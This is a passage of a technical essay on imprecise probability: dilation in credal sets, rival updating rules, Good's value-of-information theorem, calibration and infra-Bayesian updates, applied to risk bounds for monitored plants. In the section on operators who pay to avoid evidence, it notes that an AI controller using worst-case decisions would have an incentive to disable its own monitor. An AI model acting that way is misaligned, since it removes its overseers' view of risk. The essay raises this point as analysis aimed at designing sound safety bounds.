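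That explanation fits the painted coin. The monitor dilates the probability of harm without anyone learning such a statement, and the result seems less strange there. Suppose two engineers agree that the plant causes harm in 1% of runs, but the first thinks amber is the warning and the second thinks blue is. When amber comes on, the first puts the probability of harm at 2% and the second puts it at zero. Neither is being unreasonable, and the encyclopedia makes the same point about a group of people who disagree over p.

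Pedersen and Wheeler raise a different objection to the premise in *Demystifying Dilation*, arguing that some credal sets dilate only because they were badly built. They call dilation proper if the set correctly reflects what is known about how the events are related, and improper if it doesn't. If the engineers know that a timer with no connection to the plant controls the light, every distribution in their set should make the light independent of harm. A set that allows any relation between the two then dilates improperly, and the remedy is to correct the set. If nobody knows what controls the light, the dilation is proper, and Pedersen and Wheeler regard it as a useful warning of a possible interaction.

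They also argue that a designer can sometimes avoid dilation without knowing that two events are independent under every distribution. It may be enough that the signal is epistemically irrelevant, meaning that the event's interval stays the same after every reading. Their example is a coin so thick that it lands on its edge 40% of the time and on its black and white faces 30% of the time each. When it lands on its edge, someone announces "black" or "white" for unknown reasons. The probability of "black" lies between 0.3 and 0.7 on each of two tosses, and hearing one result leaves the interval for the other unchanged, even though the announcer may be linking the two results.

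Pedersen and Wheeler use this distinction to seek a compromise between White and his critic James Joyce. In their version of the puzzle, someone tosses the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias from the previous section, and announces whether they match. They hold that the announcement can be irrelevant to how the fair coin landed, even though seeing the fair coin dilates the probability that the coins match. No single credal set can have both properties. Every distribution in the set gives the fair coin a probability of one half of landing heads. If the announcement doesn't change that probability under any of them, then "the fair coin landed heads" and "the coins match" are independent under every distribution, and neither can dilate the other.

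Pedersen and Wheeler get both results by constructing the joint distributions differently for the two questions. A verifier that must bound several events with one world model can't do that. The monitor's light, too, must be independent of harm under every distribution if it leaves the probability of harm at exactly 1%. Epistemic irrelevance is weaker than this independence only when the original probability is an interval.

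They also offer a betting test in which a bettor guesses how the fair coin landed and, if the two coins match, wins one euro for a right guess or loses one for a wrong guess. A bettor who guesses by tossing another fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the bias of the second coin, so keeping the estimate at one half appears to cost nothing. But this bettor breaks even because the guesses are random. Someone who gives heads a probability of one half should be just as willing to guess heads every time, and if the second coin lands heads only 10% of the time, always guessing heads loses an average of 80 cents per match. Random guessing also breaks even in the case of unknown interaction, where Pedersen and Wheeler accept that the estimate should dilate, so the test can't distinguish proper from improper dilation.

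### What reflection requires of a set

Van Fraassen stated his principle for single probabilities, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to sets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, every member of a credal set satisfies the original version, because the probability it assigns today is the average of the probabilities it might assign tomorrow. White's argument needs the further assumption that the interval as a whole must obey the principle.

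Reflection is plausible because it rules out foreseeable drift. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will raise their estimate already has a reason to raise it. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, discuss an example of such drift that goes back to Lester Dubins. An event has probability one half, but its conditional probability is 1 on each of infinitely many possible readings. This can happen only if probabilities don't add up in the usual way over infinitely many exclusive events. Pedersen and Wheeler doubt that philosophers are entitled to condemn this behaviour while excusing dilation. But the cases differ in an important way, because the single distribution in Dubins's example is certain to move in a known direction, and no distribution in the monitor's credal set is.

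The risk bound does rise from 1% to 2% whichever light the monitor shows. An engineer who reads it as an estimate of risk will think the plant has become more dangerous either way. That is a good reason not to read an upper bound as an estimate. But safety rules often require people to act on the bound, and then the rise affects what they do.

### Equal intervals, different beliefs

Joyce replied in 2010 that the two outcomes lead to different beliefs even though the intervals are the same. In a passage that Topey quotes, he calls these beliefs "complementary". The distributions that give heads a high probability when "p" lands facing up give it a low probability when "not p" does. Likewise, the distribution that gives harm a 2% probability after amber gives it zero probability after blue. The engineer will end up in one of two different states with the same interval, so there is no single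 belief to adopt in advance.

Topey answers that such differences don't normally matter. Suppose Mark barely remembers his birthday party, and gives a probability of 0.3 that Amanda was there, 0.7 that Becky was, and 0.7 that Carl was. Jill has promised to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. According to Topey, Mark's probability for Amanda will rise to 0.5 in either case, so he should clearly raise it now. The two reports link Amanda to different people, but nobody thinks this excuses Mark from reflection.

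With a single distribution, though, reflection adds no constraint beyond consistency. Today's probability has to be the average of tomorrow's, so if Mark knows Jill's plan and both reports would take him to 0.5, consistency already requires 0.5, regardless of the links to Becky and Carl. In a credal set, each distribution's probabilities are averaged separately, so it matters which distribution has the high value after which reading. This seems to be the special feature of credal sets that Topey asks Joyce's defenders to identify.

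In Topey's second argument, Mark's attitude to heads after the toss is the same as his attitude to whichever claim, p or not-p, lands facing up. The toss doesn't change his attitudes to those claims. So if his attitude to heads would differ depending on which one lands facing up, he must have had different attitudes to p and not-p from the start, although he had no evidence about either.

A defender of credal sets can accept this conclusion. Like blue and yellow in the urn of marbles, p and "not p" have the same interval but aren't interchangeable. If a ticket pays 1 when a claim is true, two tickets on p have an expected value anywhere between 0 and 2, while one ticket on p and one on "not p" are together worth exactly 1. With a fair coin, two tickets on heads have the same expected value, 1, as one on heads and one on tails. Mark doesn't favour p over "not p", but the relation between them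 affects what he can conclude about combinations.

Joyce's reply therefore succeeds against White's argument, at least for someone who keeps the whole credal set. But an operator whose screen shows only "risk of harm: 0% to 2%" sees the same range after either light and can't recover the difference from it.

### Good's theorem

The argument from free evidence starts from a theorem about single distributions. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, although Pedersen and Wheeler trace the idea to unpublished work by Frank Ramsey and an earlier proof by Leonard Savage. Suppose an operator must choose an action and can first see a signal at no cost. Write E(a) for the expected value of action a, and E(a | B) for its expected value after reading B. The value of acting at once is the largest E(a), and each E(a) is an average over the possible readings:

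E(a) = Σ P(B) × E(a | B)

An operator who looks first can choose the best action for each reading, so the value of looking is

Σ P(B) × max E(a | B),

where the maximum is over actions. On every reading, the best action for that reading is at least as good as any action chosen beforehand. The value of looking is therefore at least as large as the value of acting at once. It is strictly larger unless some single action is best on every reading that has positive probability.

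Suppose running the plant is worth 1, harm subtracts 80, and stopping is worth 0. Running is then worth 1 − 80 × P(harm) on average, which is 0.2 at a risk of 1% and zero at a risk of 1.25%. If the operator knows that all the harm happens under amber, running is worth −0.6 under amber and 1 under blue. An operator who looks at the light will therefore run only under blue, which raises the average from 0.2 to 0.5. If the operator knows that the light is unrelated to harm, looking makes no difference.

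Critics of credal sets add to the theorem the claims that a rational person never does better by refusing free evidence and that a person with a dilating credal set sometimes does. If both claims are true, credal sets are irrational. After Good's 1967 paper, Levi and Seidenfeld reported to him a case in which a person with a dilating credal set does better by refusing free evidence. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, his 1974 response is the first published record of dilation.

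The claim about rational people is less secure than it looks because, as Pedersen and Wheeler emphasise, Good's result requires people to be certain that they will keep the same preferences, update by conditioning and maximise expected value. Suppose the light is known to be unrelated to harm, but the crew panics and stops the plant whenever it sees amber. Showing the crew the light halves the value of the plant from 0.2 to 0.1, so even a manager with a precise distribution would cover the light. Refusing free evidence can be sensible for anyone who expects their later choices to conflict with their present plan, so the question is why a credal set would create such a conflict.

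### An operator who pays to avoid evidence

Suppose the operator doesn't know how the light is related to harm, and always chooses the action with the highest worst-case value, a rule decision theorists call Γ-maximin. Before the light comes on, the risk is 1% under every distribution, so the worst-case value of running is 0.2 and the operator runs the plant. After either amber or blue, the risk could be as high as 2%, so the worst-case value of running is −0.6 and the operator stops. The table gives the average value of each policy under three of the distributions in the set.

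| Policy | All harm under amber | Light unrelated to harm | All harm under blue | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run whatever the light | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Run only under blue | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Run only under amber | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who looks at the light will always stop, which under every distribution in the set is worse than always running. An operator who foresees this would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to keep the light covered. An AI controller that chose actions this way would have the same incentive to disable its own monitor.

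Pedersen and Wheeler describe a betting version. A person chooses between a bet that pays $1 if an event occurs and loses $1 if it doesn't, and a certain loss of 50 cents. When the event's probability is exactly one half, the bet is clearly better because its expected value is zero. Learning the result of a coin toss then dilates that probability to between 0.1 and 0.9. The bet's worst-case expected value falls to −80 cents, so a cautious person chooses to lose 50 cents, whichever way the coin landed.

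Good's proof fails here because it uses one distribution to weigh all the readings, while the cautious operator uses a different one for each. After seeing amber, the operator uses the distribution in which amber is the warning, and after seeing blue, the one in which blue is the warning. The two worst values average −0.6, but no distribution in the set makes running that bad overall. Only a rectangular set, in which the worst case can be chosen separately after each reading, would contain such a distribution.

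For this plant, the mistake only reduces output, since stopping harms nobody, but stopping other systems can do harm. Suppose shutting down a hospital ventilator carries a 1.5% probability of harm, while leaving it on carries exactly 1%, and a monitor dilates that 1% to between 0% and 2%. An operator who minimises the upper probability of harm will shut the ventilator down after either reading. Dilation combined with this cautious rule therefore raises the patient's probability of harm from 1% to 1.5% under every distribution in the set.

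### The credal set or the decision rule

Seidenfeld blames the decision rule. Levi's alternative, E-admissibility, permits any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. After amber, running is best under the distributions that put the risk below 1.25%, and stopping is best under those that put it above, so the operator may do either. The same is true after blue. Pedersen and Wheeler note that E-admissibility sometimes permits people to refuse free evidence but never requires them to. The operator still has a reason to cover the light if they expect to stop, but not if they expect to keep running.

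They add that a tie-breaking rule can restore Good's result completely. When several actions are permitted, the operator chooses the best one under the least informative distribution in the set. For the monitor, that is the distribution in which the light is unrelated to harm, so the operator runs the plant after either reading and is no worse off for looking. But the decision now depends on a single distribution. If amber is the warning, the operator runs the plant at a 2% risk each time it appears, and the credal set offers no protection against this.

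A rule between these extremes helps to separate the causes. Suppose the operator takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with weight w on the worst. After either light, running is then worth

(1 − w) × 1 + w × (−0.6) = 1 − 1.6w.

An operator with w above 0.625 stops after either light, and has the same reason as before to avoid looking. With w equal to 0.5, running is worth 0.2 both before and after the light, so the difficulty disappears. With w equal to 0.25, running is worth 0.2 before the light and 0.6 after it, whichever colour appears. This optimist would sell the right to run the plant for 0.3 beforehand and buy it back for 0.5 afterwards, a guaranteed loss of 0.2. A wide interval can therefore cause trouble for an optimist who values the plant afresh after each reading, as well as for an extremely cautious operator.

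The operator can keep both the credal set and the worst-case rule by choosing a whole policy in advance and sticking to it. The policy "Run whatever the light" has the best worst case in the table, at 0.2. More generally, free evidence can't lower the worst-case value of the best policy, because ignoring the evidence is always an available policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele also found a way to save part of Good's result for credal sets.

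The policy may be hard to stick to, because an operator who sees amber must keep running even though the conditional bound is 2%, above the break-even risk of 1.25%. A person might reasonably refuse. Software can be made to follow a policy fixed before deployment, which suits an advance bound, but the designer would have to defend that policy to a regulator who saw the conditional bound.

The same conflict between single steps and whole policies can arise without any evidence. Adam Elga (2010) considered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has a worst case of −10, so a cautious person who considers them separately refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), replies that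 people's intuitions about such sequences are complicated, and that the cases support imprecise probabilities. Even if Moss is right about people, a designer would prefer a system that evaluated the two bets together and accepted both.

Another response is to permit only credal sets that can't dilate. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine this option alongside changes to the updating rule. For the monitor, this could mean assuming that amber never signals a lower risk than blue. The risk would then be 1% to 2% after amber and 0% to 1% after blue, so there would be no dilation. But the cautious operator would run only under blue. In the worst case, where the light is unrelated to harm, this policy is worth 0.1, while covering the light and always running is still worth 0.2. Banning dilation would therefore not stop the operator from giving up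 value to avoid evidence.

More data would give the cautious operator a reason to uncover the light. With the record from the previous section, in which amber came before 70 of 100 harmful runs, running only under blue is worth at least 0.18, so the operator still does slightly worse by looking. If amber came before 700 of 1,000, its long-run share would be between about 67% and 73%, and looking would be worth at least 0.24.

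## Other rules for updating a set of probabilities

The cautious operator in the previous section conditioned every distribution on the light and then planned for the worst case. Bradley and Steele ask whether a different updating rule could avoid dilation. Some rules avoid it for some credal sets, but a lower risk bound is useful only if it is still sound.

Let r(B) be the risk bound that a rule gives after reading B. It can be sound in two senses:

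For each run: r(B) ≥ P(harm | B) for every P in K and every reading B

On average: Σ P(B) × r(B) ≥ P(harm) for every P in K

A bound that is sound for each run is also sound on average, because P(harm) is the average of P(harm | B) over the readings. The generalized Bayes rule gives the smallest bounds that are sound for each run, so any rule that gives a smaller bound is not sound for each run. In the monitor example, with amber and blue equally frequent, the generalized Bayes bound is 2% after either light, although 1% would be sound on average.

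### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

The generalized Bayes rule finds the largest value of the ratio P(A and B) / P(B). The statistician Arthur Dempster's rule of 1967 instead divides one maximum by another:

U(A | B) = sup P(A and B) / sup P(B)

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative. It does the same with minimums:

L(A | B) = inf P(A and B) / inf P(B)

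For both rules, the other end of the interval follows from U(A | B) = 1 − L(not A | B).

In the monitor example, every distribution gives amber a probability of one half, so the denominator is always the same. The largest probability of "harm and amber" is 0.01, so Dempster's upper bound is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. The geometric rule also gives 0% to 2%. Neither rule reduces dilation when the signal's probability is known.

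The rules give different answers in an example that the statistician Andrew Gelman published in 2006. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both then reports a "match", meaning either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 1, while Dempster's rule makes it exactly one half. Before the report, heads and tails each have probability one half, and either fighter could win in each case. Dempster's rule removes the outcomes the report excludes without changing those probabilities, so "heads and the boxer wins" and "tails and the wrestler wins" get one half each. A report of a mismatch would also have made the boxer's chance one half. The geometric rule is undefined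 here because some distributions in the set give a match zero probability, which makes the denominator zero.

Gong and Meng point out that the witness could mean two things. The witness may have seen both events and noticed that the results happened to agree. The coin is then no evidence about the fighters, and the generalized Bayes answer is reasonable. Or the witness may know that the coin somehow decides the fight, in which case the boxer's chance really is one half. The choice of rule therefore depends on how the report came about, which may be unclear from the report.

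The two rules have a simple interpretation when the credal set is 2-monotone, meaning that L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) for all events A and B. Dempster's rule then amounts to conditioning only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and the geometric rule to conditioning only those that gave it the lowest. The geometric rule seems hard to justify in a safety case because it keeps only the worst predictors of the evidence.

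The choice of rule can change the bounds substantially, as it does for the controller from the first section. After an alarm, the probability of harm is 15.4% under the high-risk model and 3.5% under the low-risk one. Dempster's formula gives a range of 14.7% to 15.4%, and the geometric formula gives 3.5% to 4.3%. If the high-risk model is right, the geometric upper bound is far too low. The geometric formula is also unsound on average, because under that model its upper bounds for "alarm" and "quiet" average about 0.35%, while the probability of harm is 1%.

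### Sure loss and constriction

A rule incurs sure loss if the whole interval for an event moves above its old position on every reading, or below it on every reading. The standard example has three prisoners, A, B and C, one of whom will be spared at random. Prisoner A asks the guard to name another prisoner who will be executed, and the guard truthfully says "B". If A is the one to be spared, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let δ be the probability that he would say "B" in that case. Then

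P(A is spared | guard says "B") = δ / (1 + δ),

which ranges from 0 to 1/2. The generalized Bayes rule gives this whole interval, Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 and the geometric rule gives exactly 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard says "C".

Under Dempster's rule, A's chance therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says. Someone who bets on these numbers would sell for 0.35 a ticket that pays 1 if A is spared, then buy it back for 0.49 after the guard speaks. Now suppose that one of three generators, A, B and C, will fail tonight, and a diagnostic names either B or C as one that won't. The geometric rule puts A's risk at zero after either report, although A fails on a third of such nights.

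Gong and Meng prove that the generalized Bayes rule never incurs sure loss. Its interval always contains the intervals from the other two rules, so if either of them dilates an event, the generalized Bayes rule does too. They also show that the geometric rule shares the inertia of the generalized Bayes rule. Only Dempster's rule can narrow a vacuous interval, as it does for the boxer, but it can incur sure loss.

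For 2-monotone sets they also prove that whenever one of Dempster's rule and the geometric rule dilates an event on a two-valued signal, the other contracts it. They illustrate this with an invented election poll in which some people leave out their party, their candidate or both. Before anyone's party is known, a candidate's support is between 30% and 70%. Learning that a voter belongs to either party gives these intervals:

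| Rule | Support after learning the party |
|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 17% to 83% |
| Dempster | 29% to 71% |
| Geometric | 33% to 67% |

The theorem doesn't cover the monitor because the monitor's credal set isn't 2-monotone. The lower probabilities of "harm or amber" (0.50) and "harm and amber" (0) add up to less than the separate lower probabilities of harm and amber, which total 0.51. Both rules dilate the probability interval for harm in this case.

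In *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023) study contraction, which they call constriction. It can't happen under the generalized Bayes rule when the set is closed and the signal has finitely many readings, and they examine what happens when one or both conditions are dropped. Constriction is still impossible with finitely many readings if the set isn't closed. If the set is closed but the signal has infinitely many readings, the interval can't narrow by at least some fixed amount at each end on every reading. Their example of constriction drops both conditions, using the open interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and a signal with infinitely many readings. Each reading gives a single probability inside the interval, but some of these probabilities are arbitrarily close to 0.4 or 0.6.

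Caprio and Seidenfeld also state that the geometric rule can't constrict an event's probability range under every possible observation. The poll is a counterexample because the rule narrows the range from 30–70% to 33–67% for members of either party.

Constriction is a warning sign for a risk bound. If an updating rule lowers the bound below U(harm) on every reading, the new bounds average less than U(harm). They are therefore unsound on average under any distribution that gives harm its upper probability. This holds for any updating rule.

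A set of probabilities can also constrict without new evidence about the world. Caprio and Seidenfeld describe a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot in which experts repeatedly replace their own distributions with weighted averages of everyone's until they agree. If one engineer held the high-risk model of the controller, another held the low-risk model, and both gave the two models equal weight, they would settle on the average of the two risks without learning anything about the controller.

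### Dropping distributions that predicted badly

A gentler rule than Dempster's keeps every distribution that predicted the evidence reasonably well. The designer chooses a cut-off α between 0 and 1, conditions each P in K for which

P(B) ≥ α × U(B),

and discards the others. Setting α to zero gives the generalized Bayes rule, apart from distributions that gave the evidence probability zero. Setting it to 1 keeps only the best predictors. The first section used the same kind of cut-off, at 5%, to build a credal set from test runs.

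This rule can overcome inertia. For the controller with a working sensor and a starting interval of 0 to 1 for harm, a 5% cut-off lowers the upper bound to about 21% after two quiet readings and 2.2% after three, because the rule drops the distributions that put the probability of harm near 1. These figures assume that repeated readings are independent given whether harm is coming.

In the monitor example, every distribution in the set assigns amber the same probability, so the rule drops none of them and does not help. In the boxer example, any cut-off up to one half leaves the interval at 0 to 1.

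The rule risks dropping the true distribution P. This happens only when some extreme point Q of the credal set assigned the evidence more than 1/α times the probability that P did. For any particular Q, the total probability under P of all such readings is less than α times their total under Q, and so at most α. With N extreme points, the chance of dropping P is therefore at most N × α.

That may be acceptable in ordinary statistics, but a risk bound has to allow for it. With two extreme points and a 5% cut-off, the allowance is 10 percentage points, which is far too large for a 1% limit. To keep the allowance to 0.1 points, the designer would need a cut-off of 0.05%, and dropping anything would then take much more evidence.

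### Ignoring the evidence

An operator can also leave the credal set unchanged. The monitor's risk bound then stays at 1% after either light. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor has no idea which, so many doctors would disregard the address.

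They prove that this is the best policy in the worst case when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, the credal set allows every possible relation between signal and outcome, and the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. Suppose that harm has a probability of 1%, and that nobody knows how often the light is amber or what it means. Conditioning on either light then gives an interval of 0 to 1 for the probability of harm. An operator who conditions, and then predicts whether harm will occur so as to minimise the worst-case chance of error, will toss a coin and be wrong half the time, whereas one who ignores the light and always predicts "no harm" will be wrong 1% of the time.

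Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give a more general condition. Ignoring the signal is optimal in advance if, for every distribution of outcomes that the credal set allows, the set also contains a version in which the signal is independent of the outcome. This condition covers the monitor, where amber's probability is fixed. No policy had a better worst case than running the plant whatever the light showed, because in one of the distributions the light is unrelated to harm, so looking at it can't help.

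The condition fails once the data rule out independence, and with enough records the signal becomes worth using. A designer who ignores a signal should therefore keep recording it.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict between the best policy in advance and the best action afterwards by describing two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie chooses a distribution from the set before anyone sees the signal, and the best policy in advance remains the right strategy after the signal arrives. In the second, the bookie sees the signal before choosing, and the right strategy is to condition each distribution in the set on the signal and then choose the action with the best worst-case expected result.

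The first game suits a plant whose wiring is unknown but fixed, and the second suits an intruder who sees the light before deciding how to interfere. Such an intruder could cause harm in 2% of runs, so the original claim that harm has a probability of exactly 1% would be false. The two games lead to compatible decisions if the credal set is rectangular, because the set then already includes everything the second bookie could do.

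Sometimes neither conditioning on an observation nor ignoring it is best. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. Always switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching and suppose that nobody knows how the host chooses between the other two doors when neither has the prize. Always switching is still the best policy to choose in advance. But a contestant who ignores which door the host opens will stay put to avoid the penalty, and one who conditions on it and guards against the worst case will switch only about half the time.

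A precise alternative is to average over the possible relations between signal and harm. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern spread probability evenly over how often the signal appears in each kind of case. At first, the signal does not change the prediction. If the risk of harm is 1%, a single past case of harm under amber raises the predicted risk under amber to about 1.33%. They show that with few records, such predictions can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the signal, though the problem disappears as records accumulate.

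There is also a middle course for an operator who isn't sure what the light showed. Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, extend to credal sets a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the conditional probabilities using new weights for the readings. If the operator of the monitored plant thinks there is a 70% chance that the light was amber, the probability of harm is

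0.7 × 2x + 0.3 × (0.02 − 2x) = 0.006 + 0.8x.

Since x lies between 0 and 0.01, this ranges from 0.6% to 1.4%. A clearer view of the light would widen the interval, to at most 0% to 2%.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days for which the forecast is 10%, and likewise for every other forecast. Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to credal sets. They group all the readings after which a rule gives the same set of probabilities for the outcome. The rule is calibrated if conditioning only on the reading being in the group gives that same set.

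The generalized Bayes rule fails this test for the monitor. It gives 0% to 2% whichever light shows, so the group consists of all runs, and harm has a probability of exactly 1% in that group. Ignoring the light passes the test. The generalized Bayes rule at least fails in the safe direction, because Grünwald and Halpern prove that for a convex credal set it can be too wide in this sense but never too narrow. If the set is also rectangular, the rule is calibrated.

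However, the test's result depends on the intervals after amber and blue happening to match. If amber appears only 1% of the time, they differ, so each light forms its own group and the generalized Bayes rule passes automatically. A rule that ignores the evidence always passes, even if the signal reveals the outcome perfectly.

For this reason Grünwald and Halpern also define sharp calibration. A calibrated rule is sharply calibrated if no other calibrated rule gives a smaller set on some readings while always giving a set contained in the first rule's. If the credal set is convex, there is at least one way to group the readings so that conditioning only on the group is sharply calibrated. The monitor's light has two colours, which can only be kept separate or grouped together. Grouping them together, which means ignoring the light, is sharply calibrated here, even when amber lights are rare.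 But it supports 1% only as a figure for all runs, since in some distributions the risk on amber runs is higher.

### Keeping track of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for AI agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI safety. Its update carries forward the value of the branches that the agent didn't observe. After reading B, each distribution P becomes a pair:

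m(A) = P(A and B)

b = the expected loss under P on all readings other than B

The measure m isn't divided by P(B), so it keeps a record of how probable the reading was. The number b depends on what the agent would have done after the other readings. The agent then chooses the action a with the smallest worst-case total:

max over P in K of [ m(loss from a) + b ]

If the operator runs the plant under both lights and counts each harm as a loss of 1, then after amber, m(harm) is x and b is 0.01 − x. The total is 0.01 for every x, so the bound stays at 1%. A distribution that makes amber dangerous also makes blue safe, and the pair records both facts.

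With the same calculation, the operator sticks to the best policy. In the previous section, running had a value of 1 and harm subtracted 80. When the operator sees amber and had planned to run if the light had been blue, the worst-case total value is 0.2 for running and −0.3 for stopping. The operator therefore keeps running, as planned, and has no reason to cover the light.

The drawback is that the 1% figure applies to the policy, not to the run in progress. When the light is amber, a worker beside the plant may face a 2% risk, and the lower risk under a blue light does nothing to protect them. The agent must also know what it would have done on readings that never occurred, which is easy for a fixed program but harder for a system that is still learning.

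The full theory then shifts and rescales the totals, which doesn't affect the choice of action. A safety engineer should leave out that step when reporting risk, because for the monitor it subtracts the worst-case harm under blue, which is also 1%, and reduces the bound to zero.

### Repeated updates

A deployed system will update its credal set many times. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) treat an updating rule as a function from credal sets to credal sets, and ask when applying it repeatedly leads to a fixed point, a set that the rule leaves unchanged. At least one fixed point exists if the space of outcomes is compact, as any finite space is, and small changes to the starting set cause only small changes to the result. If the rule also brings any two credal sets closer together, by a margin that may depend on how far apart they were, there is only one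 fixed point, and repeated updating converges to it from every starting set.

They apply the second result to credal Bayesian deep learning, which updates several priors for a neural network with several models of the data. The general theorem holds, but this application fails because Bayesian updating doesn't always bring distributions closer together. Suppose two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the evidence is twice as likely if the event is true than if it is false. The probabilities become 0.18 and 0.33, so the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

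Credal sets often shrink in practice. In a simulation by Caprio and colleagues, three normal priors for an unknown quantity have means of 2, 3 and −2, and the true value is 0. After 100 observations that average zero, the three means would be within 0.03 of each other. The same model of how the observations relate to the quantity applies to all three priors. The monitor's distributions differ on how the lights relate to harm, so after a log of a million lights that didn't record whether harm occurred, the interval for harm after the next amber light would still be 0% to 2%.

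Convergence is also not evidence that a rule is sound. A rule that returned "0% to 0.1%" whatever the evidence would converge in one step. The vacuous interval is a fixed point of the generalized Bayes rule in the inertia example, and every credal set is a fixed point for an operator who ignores the evidence. Caprio and colleagues leave for future work the rules that drop poorly performing models, although those rules are the most likely to narrow a vacuous interval.

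### Bounds for a run and bounds for a policy

The table compares the rules on the monitor and the boxer. The last two columns show whether the upper bound is sound for every credal set, assuming that the set contains the true distribution and that this distribution gives the evidence positive probability.

| Rule | Harm after amber | Boxer wins after "match" | Sound for each run | Sound on average |
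|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0% to 2% | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Dempster | 0% to 2% | 1/2 | No | No |
| Geometric | 0% to 2% | Undefined | No | No |
| Dropping poor predictors (α = 5%) | 0% to 2% | 0 to 1 | Unless it drops the true distribution | Only with an allowance for that error |
| Ignoring the evidence | 1% | 0 to 1 | No | Yes, if actions ignore it too |
| Infra-Bayesian, without rescaling | 1%, for the policy | 0 to 1, for the policy | No | Yes, for the stated policy |

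A conditional bound must be sound for each run, and only the generalized Bayes rule provides such a bound without further assumptions. An advance bound only needs to be sound on average, and a regulator who insisted on the generalized Bayes bound after every reading would reject good policies.

The infra-Bayesian update gives the same 1% bound for the monitor as ignoring the evidence, but the two differ once the operators' actions depend on the light. Suppose the operators believe blue is safe and double the plant's load under it, which doubles the probability of harm on those runs. The total risk is then x + 2 × (0.01 − x), which reaches 2% if all the harm occurs under blue. The old 1% bound is no longer sound for this policy, but the infra-Bayesian total includes the effect of the doubled load and correctly rises to 2%.

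## Bounds computed stage by stage

A verifier usually bounds the risk of a long run by working backwards. It finds a bound for each situation that could arise at the last step, averages those bounds over the readings that lead there, and repeats this until it reaches the start. This gives the exact risk for a single distribution, but with a credal set the conditional bounds may come from different distributions, so their average may not equal the risk under any distribution in the set. For example, the correct bound given either of the monitor's two lights is 2%, so the average is also 2%, although the plant causes harm in exactly 1% of runs.

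### Counting the same harm many times

The gap grows with the number of readings. Suppose the monitor has k readings, each with probability 1/k, and nobody knows how any of them relates to harm. As before, the bound after a reading is the probability of harm divided by the probability of the reading, capped at 100%:

U(harm | reading) = min(0.01 / (1/k), 1) = min(0.01k, 1).

All k bounds are equal, so their average is also min(0.01k, 1). This average is 10% with ten readings and 100% with a hundred. The true upper bound on the probability of harm is still 1%, because in every distribution the k probabilities of "harm and this reading" add up to 0.01. The stage-by-stage calculation assigns the whole 0.01 to each reading, so it counts the same harm k times.

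If the readings have unequal probabilities qᵢ and harm has probability h, the recombined bound is the sum of min(qᵢ, h) over the readings. A reading rarer than harm adds only its own probability, so the bound depends mostly on how many readings are at least as probable as harm.

The number of possible readings grows quickly over time. Suppose a light at a plant shows one of two colours each hour, and all sequences of colours are equally likely. After six hours there are 64 possible sequences. If nobody knows how the sequences relate to harm, the recombined bound is 64%, and after the seventh hour it is vacuous.

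Such a bound is loose but never unsound. For every distribution P in the credal set,

P(A) = Σ P(B) × P(A | B) ≤ Σ P(B) × U(A | B).

An engineer who already knows that the plant's risk is 1% can ignore the 2%. The looser bound matters when the analysis has only been done stage by stage, so nobody has calculated the overall figure. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this loosening by carrying forward the harm expected under the readings that were not observed.

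### Rectangular sets

The stage-by-stage bound is exact if the credal set already contains the patchwork distribution that the calculation uses. The economists Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, give the condition for this. Take a signal with readings B₁ and B₂ and any three members of the set, M, P and Q. Build a new distribution R by setting, for every event A,

R(A) = M(B₁) × P(A | B₁) + M(B₂) × Q(A | B₂).

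R takes its probabilities for the readings from M, and its probabilities for what follows each reading from P or Q. The set is rectangular if it contains every R built this way. With more stages, the same must hold after every possible history.

The two bounds are equal when the set is rectangular. Let V be the stage-by-stage bound, which is the largest value of Σ M(B) × U(A | B) over all members M. By the inequality above, U(A) is at most V. To show that U(A) is also at least V, take the M that produces V and, for each reading B, a member whose conditional probability of A equals U(A | B). A rectangular set contains the distribution R that combines M's probabilities for the readings with these conditional probabilities, and R(A) = V. If no member reaches one of these maxima, the argument still works with members that come arbitrarily close. Applying it from the last stage back to the first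 extends the result to any number of stages.

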